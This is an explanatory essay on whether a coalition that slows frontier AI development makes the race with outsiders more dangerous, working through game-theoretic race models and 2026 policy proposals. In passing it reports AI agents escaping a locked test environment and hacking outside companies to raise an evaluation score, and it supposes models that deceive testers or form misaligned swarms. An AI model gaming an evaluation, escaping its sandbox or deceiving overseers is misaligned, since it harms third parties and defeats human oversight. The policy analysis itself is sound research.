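# Does a coalition that slows its own AI development make the race more dangerous?

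## The question, and what a partial agreement changes

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The companies compete for customers and investors, and their governments compete for economic and military advantage. In 2026, many of the people who build these models began to ask for a slower pace because they believe the models are improving faster than anyone's ability to control them. An agreement to slow down is more likely to bind some of the serious competitors, such as the companies of one country or a group of allied states, than all of them. Researchers disagree about whether such a partial agreement makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

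In the case that dominates the American debate, the leading US companies slow down together, the Chinese companies do not, and the US lead narrows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at full speed the US companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 18 months and the Chinese companies in 26, a gap of eight months. The real gap is uncertain. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, published by the think tank Brookings, puts it at "several months or more". The US companies now agree on rules that stretch their 18 months to 24. They gain six months for testing and safety research, but their lead shrinks to two months. If they find in month 24 that the new system deceives its testers, they have two months to repair it before the Chinese companies reach the same level. Without the agreement, they would have done less safety research before finding the fault, but they would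 have had eight months to repair it.

Some well-known mathematical models of technology races predict that competitors take fewer precautions when the race is close. If that is right, the agreement could make the race more dangerous.

### How the question became practical

Until the summer of 2026, this was mostly a problem for theorists. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security evaluation. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They also acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for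 safety slowdown*. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, by Carnegie Endowment researchers Leicht and Singer (2026), reports that about 1,400 had signed by mid-September. Singer quotes the signatories' request for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is that the OpenAI agents pursued goals nobody had given them, a degree of misalignment that could have caused catastrophic damage in a more capable system.

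His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that others can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and that they can verify compliance.

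Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in this order and that some may be much harder than others. If the democracies coordinate and China stays out, the result is the American case above.

The next day, 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). His reason was that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). President Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

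What the White House did want became clear on 29 September, when Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should maintain four layers of control:

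- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

None of the four layers limits speed. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory duty, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

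In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

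Meanwhile, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the US in September, the US and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The dialogue covers the testing of advanced models but contains no commitment to slow their development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

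A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced one concrete result, an agreement between both presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said US laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the agreement and the chip restrictions, and lists the next meeting for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

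### The terms

A *partial agreement* restrains frontier AI development by some, but not all, of the states and companies capable of it. Those it binds are the *coalition*, and the rest are *outsiders*. The *lead* is how many months the coalition is ahead of the nearest outsider. That outsider need not be Chinese. Leicht notes that part of the American industry has not joined the call for pacing, and he thinks that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

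*Safety effort* means the precautions that slow a developer down, such as holding back a finished model for another month of tests. Precautions that take no extra time are a separate and easier matter, because a race gives nobody a reason to skip them.

*Hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard stays at *h* per month for *T* months, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

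1 − e^(−*hT*).

With a hazard of 0.5% a month, the total risk is 8.6% over 18 months and 11.3% over 24, so slowing down does not by itself reduce the risk. A coalition that stretches the run-up to the dangerous level from 18 months to 24 lowers the total risk during that period only if the extra care cuts the monthly hazard by more than a quarter.

Hazards also add up across developers, since everyone suffers if anyone loses control of a sufficiently powerful system. To a first approximation, the total hazard is *h* = *h*(coalition) + *h*(outsiders). An agreement directly affects the coalition's part, but it affects the outsiders' part only by changing what they want to do or are able to do.

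An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Everyone may be safer if all slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. A binding agreement with penalties can make slowing down the better choice for its members. Outsiders face no penalties and now compete with a slower leader. They may speed up because they have a better chance of winning, relax because the leader looks less threatening, or carry on as before. Most of the dispute is about which of these they would do, and how strongly.

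### Three kinds of restraint

People use "slow down" for measures that reduce a coalition's lead by very different amounts. *Safety standards* govern how a developer works, requiring it to assess the risks, test before release, and admit auditors. The White House Accord is an agreement of this kind. Standards reduce the lead only where the checks delay the work, so a company that runs its audits alongside training may lose very little.

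A *speed limit* caps the rate of progress, so it reduces the coalition's lead unless outsiders slow down too. Nobody has settled what such a limit would measure. Leicht's candidates include capability thresholds, the allocation of compute (the chips and computing time developers use to train, study and run models), and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because a limit on training runs that doesn't restrict research may slow a coalition much less than its members intend.

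A *full pause* stops all work on more capable models. If outsiders keep their speed, the coalition loses a month of its lead for each month it pauses, so a coalition eight months ahead has no lead left after eight months.

*Pacing*, the word that both the letter and Amodei use, means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He describes companies taking adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming it, which blurs the line between a standard and a speed limit. A rule that no model goes forward until evaluators approve it is formally a standard, but it works as a pause whenever evaluators withhold approval.

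### What to compare a partial agreement with

The same agreement can look good or bad depending on the alternative. The useful comparisons are with no agreement, with a *common rule* that limits the speed of every competitor, and with the same partial agreement plus measures that slow the outsiders. The comparison below uses the numbers from the opening example and assumes that each measure aimed at the Chinese companies delays them by six months.

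| Case | US companies arrive | Chinese companies arrive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | month 18 | month 26 | 8 months |
| Partial agreement alone | month 24 | month 26 | 2 months |
| Common rule | month 24 | month 32 | 8 months |
| Partial agreement plus tighter chip controls | month 24 | month 32 | 8 months |

The partial agreement alone produces the smallest lead, and its critics usually have this version in mind. The figures hold only if the Chinese companies' speed does not depend on the Americans' speed, which is doubtful because companies that are behind learn from those ahead.

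A common rule and tighter chip controls lead to the same dates in this example, but they are not equally safe. Under a common rule, the Chinese companies face the same limits as everyone else and can put their six extra months into safety work. If chip controls cause the delay instead, the companies are short of chips during those months but have no new reason to be careful, and the controls may make them more afraid.

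Amodei's proposal belongs in the table's bottom row. He wants the US to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to this end. But the US can tighten chip controls without slowing its own companies, and in November it did. If it would have done so anyway, the agreement should be compared with chip controls alone, which give a lead of 14 months in the example. The agreement then still shortens the lead by six months. Its supporters can count the controls in its favour only if the agreement makes them tighter or easier to pass.

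Here, a partial agreement makes matters worse if it raises the chance of catastrophe above what it would have been with no agreement. An agreement that falls short of a common rule may still be better than no agreement. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of losing control of powerful AI systems, or of an AI-assisted biological attack. Amodei's nearer-term example is a swarm of misaligned agents that takes over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, which he fears could be possible within six to twelve months.

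A second concern is who ends up ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Johnson's remark about China raises the same concern, since he was warning that the US would lose first place, not that a moratorium would make an accident more likely. An agreement could lower the chance of catastrophe and still give the lead to an authoritarian state. Someone who considers that outcome nearly as bad as the catastrophe could reasonably reject the agreement. The two concerns need separate estimates before anyone weighs them against each other.

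### Two claims about the lead

On one view, a lead is a safety margin. A developer far enough ahead can stop when its models become truly dangerous, do safety work on those models, and move on before anyone overtakes it. This is *spending a lead*, and a coalition can spend each month only once. If it slows down too early, it uses up those months on weaker models, from which researchers can learn less. Amodei applies the same reasoning to 2023, when he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about aligning later ones. He believes the critical moment has now come, and Mowshowitz reports his view that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Someone who expects that moment to come later can accept Amodei's reasoning about 2023 and conclude that the coalition should save its lead for now.

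The opposing view is that rivals will hurry less if the leader shows restraint, because they hurry partly out of fear of what the leader would do with a decisive advantage. A coalition that commits to limits, and lets outside evaluators confirm that it keeps to them, gives rivals less to fear. They can then put more effort into safety, and may eventually join. On this view, the coalition gives up months of progress but reduces the danger from developers it does not control, which a larger lead could not do. Beijing first dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", although Singer doubts that this position is permanent.

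Both claims can be true. A coalition that slows down might calm its rivals a little but also lose most of the time it would need at the end of the race, so the answer depends on how large each effect is.

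## Why a smaller lead can mean less safety: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The claim that a smaller lead means less safety comes from a short mathematical model. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on precautions. If everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Researchers still use the model as a starting point. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call it foundational but add that it leaves out why the players invest in the race at all.

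### The set-up

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could develop AI with its talent, money and equipment if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone, including the winner.

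A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of *e* = 0.4 in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety is *s*, the winner's expected payoff is *s* and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*. Losers therefore also want the winner to be careful, unless their enmity is 1.

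Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so *µ* measures how much capability counts compared with precautions. At *µ* = 2, the capability gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice that reduction. When *µ* is close to 0, the teams are so evenly matched that cutting precautions is the only way to get ahead, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

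A lead is measured on the same scale. If complete safety took a year of extra work, a lead of 0.6 would equal about seven months.

### When everyone can see the lead

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ, and both know it. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To win, the follower needs a higher score, so it has to set its own safety below *s* − Δ. It has no reason to go much lower than that, so overtaking gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower holds back as long as

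*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken. It therefore chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1, which would make the chance of disaster just over 90%. The follower would still take that risk, because at an enmity of 1 it gets nothing from the leader's victory.

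The enmity in this condition is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement, but the derivation also works with separate values. The leader's enmity then drops out of the condition, because the leader prefers to win at the highest safety level it can hold, whatever it thinks of its rival. A coalition that becomes less hostile to the outsider therefore gains no safety from that unless the outsider also becomes less averse to the coalition winning.

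The follower still competes. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a more general model that reduces to this one when chance plays no part, and they calculate the follower's safety as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. At that level the follower has the same score as the leader, so it would win if the leader became any more careful. At an enmity of 1 the follower takes no precautions, which does no harm in the 2013 model because only the winner builds anything.

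### When teams cannot see each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In the no-information case, a team doesn't even know its own capability. They argue this is close to how real AI research works, since organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

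In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability. Capable teams are likely to win anyway, so they can take more precautions. If safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kc*, the same balancing gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, so *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

The table gives the winner's safety, which is at most 1, and the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

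| What teams know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *c*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)); if *µ* ≥ *e*, add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

The lead Δ appears only in the last row. When capabilities are hidden, the size of the lead doesn't affect the winner's safety, because no team can react to a gap it can't see. Restraint can still lower safety when capabilities are hidden, because a coalition that gives up capability takes fewer precautions, but safety falls less than when they are public. With two teams and an enmity of 1, giving up 0.2 of capability lowers safety by 0.1 if only the coalition knows about it, and by 0.2 if everyone does.

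An agreement with outside evaluators, such as the one Amodei proposes, would move the race towards the public case if the evaluators published their findings. Those outside the coalition would then learn how far ahead it is and how fast the gap is closing.

### The number of competitors

With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
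|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the public case at an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The risk rises because the leader usually has a smaller lead when there are more teams. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. For a given lead, the number of teams doesn't affect how careful the leader is, since *n* does not appear in *s* = Δ/*e*. Adding a team far behind the top two therefore doesn't change the risk, because the gap between them stays the same.

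In the private case, more teams can lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, they raise it when *µ* = 2, as the table shows, but when *µ* = 5 the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only teams with low capability take risks in the private case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Later models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

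These averages describe a race in which nobody yet knows who will be ahead. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* is more useful for an agreement in 2026, when the order of the competitors is roughly known.

### A coalition that gives up part of its lead

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams only in passing and do not consider one that leaves some teams out. The calculations below apply their formula to that case and do not appear in their paper.

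In the simplest form of the backfire argument, a coalition has a lead of 0.6 over an outsider whose enmity is 1. The coalition agrees to a limit, such as a cap on its members' compute, that reduces its capability by 0.2 and does not itself make anything safer. Its lead falls to 0.4, and safety falls with it from 0.6 to 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%.

If the agreement also makes the outsider less afraid of the coalition winning, so that its enmity falls to 0.5, safety becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 20%, half of what it was without the agreement.

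In general, let the coalition give up *r* of its lead while the outsider's enmity changes from *e* to *e*′. Safety rises when

(Δ − *r*)/*e*′ > Δ/*e*, which means *e*′/*e* < 1 − *r*/Δ.

Restraint helps if the outsider's enmity falls by a larger proportion than the coalition's lead does. The coalition in the example gives up a third of its lead, so the enmity has to fall from 1 to below 0.67. Because the condition compares proportions, it also applies to leads measured in months, provided capability gaps are proportional to time. If a limit of this kind cut an American lead from eight months to two, Chinese enmity would have to fall by more than three quarters.

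A coalition whose lead is larger than the outsider's enmity can give up the difference and still choose complete safety. If its lead is 0.6 and the outsider's enmity is 0.4, for example, it can give up 0.2.

Small reductions in enmity add little safety when enmity is high. With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.8 raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raises safety from 0.5 to 1. Simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues show a similar pattern. In races where small advantages decide the outcome, danger rises steeply with enmity at first, then more slowly.

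### What could lower the outsider's enmity

In the model, enmity is the ratio of how bad a rival's victory is to how bad a disaster is. It can therefore fall even if there is no warmth between the competitors.

One way to reduce enmity is to share the winnings. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. If every team pledges a share *τ* and considers the donations *d* times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). With *d* = 0.4, pledging half lowers an enmity of 1 to 0.625.

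Their design takes effect only if all competitors sign. But a pledge by the coalition alone would bring most of the benefit, because the enmity that matters is the follower's, here the outsider's. It would become (1 − *τ*)*e* + *τd*, or 0.7 with the same numbers, which is enough to make up for losing 30% of the lead. The outsider would have to believe the pledge, though, and Bova and colleagues point out that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

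The other way is for the outsider to become more afraid of the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it is in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. They value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 1 − *W* and a disaster at −*C*, and they allow *C* to be larger than 1. This lets a disaster be worse than losing, as the 2013 model already does for every enmity below 1, although they present it as a departure from that model. On the 2013 model's scale, their payoffs amount to an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*).

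The conversion still shows how evidence of danger could lower enmity. Suppose an outsider considers defeat worth nothing (*W* = 1) and at first thinks a disaster would be as bad as victory would be good, so that *C* = 1 and its enmity is 0.5. If evidence persuades it that a disaster would be three times as bad, its enmity falls to 0.25, although its opinion of the coalition is unchanged. It would then hold back with half the lead it needed before. An agreement that comes with published evidence about misaligned systems might therefore improve safety more by making outsiders fear disaster more than by reassuring them about the coalition. Whether a leader's restraint changes what its rivals fear is a separate, empirical question.

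### When the restraint consists of precautions

A compute cap is an unfavourable example for the coalition because it reduces the coalition's capability without making its AI safer. Many proposals would have developers spend the extra time on testing and safety research, which in the model means choosing a higher safety level *s* rather than losing capability *c*.

A leader in the model already uses its lead for safety. The coalition that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter outsider chooses a safety level of 0.6 without any agreement, so a rule requiring at least 0.5 changes nothing. The agreement in the opening example, in which American companies use six months of an eight-month lead for safety work, looks harmless because they would still finish first, and in the model they would have used all eight months for safety anyway.

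A rule that requires a safety level above Δ/*e* does change the outcome. If it requires 0.8, for example, the outsider chooses a safety level just under 0.2 and wins, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

The result is different when the coalition has hardly any lead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the race without an agreement ends in disaster 90% of the time. If the coalition binds itself to complete safety, the outsider can win by setting its own safety just below 0.9, and has no reason to cut it further. The chance of disaster falls to about 10%, but the outsider wins the race.

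Conceding can leave both sides better off. The coalition's expected payoff from racing was 0.1. Even if it considers the outsider's victory 85% as bad as a disaster, conceding is worth 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. More generally, when the outsider would otherwise gamble, a coalition that commits to complete safety lowers the chance of disaster if the lead is smaller than *e*/(1 + *e*). That threshold is 0.5 when the outsider considers the coalition's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1).

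This result holds only if there is just one serious outsider. If two outsiders are close in capability, they will race each other once the coalition steps aside, and the winner's safety cannot exceed the gap between them divided by the weaker one's enmity. For two bitter outsiders 0.05 apart, the chance of disaster is 95%.

### Rivals inside the coalition, and new ones outside

So far the coalition has been a single team. Suppose instead that two American companies have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9 and a Chinese company has 1.4, all with an enmity of 1. Without an agreement, the leader's closest rival is the other American company. The gap between them is 0.1, so the leader's safety is 0.1.

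If the two American companies merge, or bind themselves to the same safety level so that neither can undercut the other, their safety is limited only by their 0.6 lead over the Chinese company. It can rise from 0.1 to 0.6. If they gave up 0.2 of capability, it could still be 0.4, four times the original level. A partial agreement can therefore reduce the danger even if it shrinks the lead over outsiders, because it ends a closer race among its own members.

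The gain is smaller, and can become a loss, if the members had little enmity toward each other to begin with. With several followers, the leader's safety can be no higher than the lowest ratio of gap to enmity among them. If the second American company's enmity is only 0.2, its ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The leader then has a safety level of 0.5 without any agreement, and giving up 0.2 of capability would reduce it to 0.4. So the case for a partial agreement depends a good deal on how fiercely the American companies compete with one another, a factor that people tend to leave out when they argue about the lead over China.

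For a similar reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, which they consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. At *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, merging three of five teams into one lowers the average chance of disaster in the public case from 67% to 53%. This calculation draws the merged team's capability at random, like any other team's. The merged team should be at least as capable as its best member, so the true reduction in risk is probably larger.

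Strict rules in an agreement can also lead some researchers and investors to start a company that the agreement does not cover. Going from three teams to four raises the risk to 61%. The new company adds to the risk only if it gets close to the leading teams.

### Adding chance

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, with two states, state 1 wins with probability

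exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's score and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. At *m* = 5, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time, and at *m* = 10 it wins 88% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 results return.

Solving their equations for an enmity of 1, with both capabilities public, gives the following chances of disaster:

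| Decisiveness | Lead of 0.6 | Lead of 0.4 | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5 | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| *m* = 10 | 51% | 65% | 80% |
| No chance involved | 40% | 60% | 100% |

A smaller lead is still more dangerous, but the effect is weaker. Giving up 0.2 of a 0.6 lead adds 20 percentage points of risk when the best score always wins, about 14 points at *m* = 10 and about 10 at *m* = 5. A tied race no longer ends in certain disaster, because cutting precautions improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. But a coalition with a good lead is less safe than the 2013 formula implies, since a careless outsider sometimes wins by luck.

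Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the American government pushed ahead. If AI follows the same course, giving up some lead early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, reduces safety less than giving it up near the end.

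Chance also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that at maximum enmity, a race is safer if teams know only their own capabilities than if they know everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm this only for very decisive races, where luck matters little. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6. Public information makes close rivals reckless, but it also shows weak teams that they can't win. Evaluators who reveal the coalition's position could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects the outcome.

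The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit the theory loosely. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities, and the space race, in which the Soviet lead was public and small, to illustrate the danger of visible ones. Both cases show governments speeding up when they thought they were behind, but they don't show how many precautions those governments dropped, which is what the model is about.

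### What else the model takes for granted

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety a team adds lowers its score by one unit. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead let developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and study how the price of compute affects that choice. If the 2013 model is changed so that each unit of safety lowers every team's score by *t* units, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*te*). A coalition that gives up a third of its lead then stays equally safe if *t* also falls by a third for every team, even when enmity stays the same. Members might achieve this by sharing their safety research with one another and with outsiders.

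In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. According to a 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, this holds only if the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. If it can do neither, the follower's AI, built with almost no precautions, could also cause a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the risk. Part of the danger then comes from the other side, so each state benefits less from its own caution and takes fewer precautions. When the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, and enmity is 1, each state chooses half the safety it would otherwise choose, unless it would otherwise have had more than enough incentive to choose complete safety. In a reply to a comment, the forum post's author describes a possible opposite effect.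 If a loser's misaligned AI could also be fatal and the chance of misalignment is high, a pause by both sides can become the only equilibrium. The results differ because the post lets each side choose whether to build, while the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model always build and choose only how carefully.

Making the choice all or nothing can also change how the lead works. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, with none. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. Take their case of well-informed enemies, in which the winner takes everything, and suppose that a disaster costs twice as much as victory is worth. Their formulas then give three different outcomes:

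| Lead | What the states do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The leader pauses, the follower races | about 6% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| None | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 0% or 15% |

Shrinking the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the danger, as in the 2013 model, because the leader no longer dares to pause. With no lead, a joint pause becomes possible, because the follower has a good enough chance of winning without racing that it no longer wants to gamble, provided it trusts the other side. With only two levels of caution, small changes in the lead can have large effects, so the exact numbers matter little. But the results show that the danger does not have to rise steadily as a lead shrinks.

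Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race over time, in which states decide when to deploy a technology they are still learning to make safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it risks deploying while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. A coalition that lets such a rival catch up would lower the shared risk, so modelling the timing of deployment can reverse the 2013 conclusion.

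In the 2013 model, each team's capability is fixed before the race begins. An outsider can cut precautions to catch up, but it cannot buy more chips, hire more researchers or copy what the leader publishes. It also cannot slow down because the leader did, or leave the race. The model can therefore show how much safety to expect from a given lead, but not how large the lead will be after outsiders respond to the coalition's agreement to slow down.

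## How far outsiders slow down when the coalition does

When a coalition slows down, outsiders may slow down too, so that each side's restraint encourages the other's, or they may speed up and offset part of the slowdown. Economists call the two sides' choices strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second.

The classic case of offsetting comes from the economics of pollution. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out the model. Every country benefits from the total cut *q* but pays only for its own, so each cuts until one more ton costs as much as it is worth to that country. If a neighbour cuts more, the next ton is worth less, and the country cuts less. For each extra ton the neighbour cuts, it changes its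 own cut by

*B*″/(*C*″ − *B*″),

where *B*″ is the (negative) rate at which the benefit of another ton falls and *C*″ the rate at which its cost rises. The result lies between −1 and 0. If the two rates are equal in size, a country that cuts ten extra tons causes one neighbour to drop five. Four such neighbours would together drop eight.

According to Brandt, Hoel concluded that when one country cuts its emissions unilaterally, total emissions at best fall by less than the cut, and at worst rise. The offset just described can't cause a rise on its own, because it never cancels the whole cut. Total emissions could rise if, for example, cutting early also weakens the country's bargaining position in later negotiations. A coalition that slows down before it has a deal with the outsiders runs the same risk, because it can no longer offer those limits in exchange for theirs.

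A coalition's slowdown can leave everyone worse off even if outsiders make up only part of the progress it forgoes. AI research is more dangerous when careless developers do it, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. If outsiders replace half of the forgone progress, and their progress is more than twice as dangerous as the coalition's would have been, the total hazard rises.

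Brandt also describes how one country's cut in emissions could lead others to cut theirs. Suppose a country learns privately that cutting emissions is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere. The others can infer this from its cut, and they may follow. The AI equivalent would be a coalition whose slowdown reveals what its researchers have learned about the dangers, or about how little some precautions cost. But Brandt warns that the country that moves first is the one that expects the most from the others, so it probably expects too much. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions.

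### Why three companies race

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains the most detailed model of this question for AI. In the model, three equal companies advance from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each company chooses how much of the rest to spend on research on more capable models.

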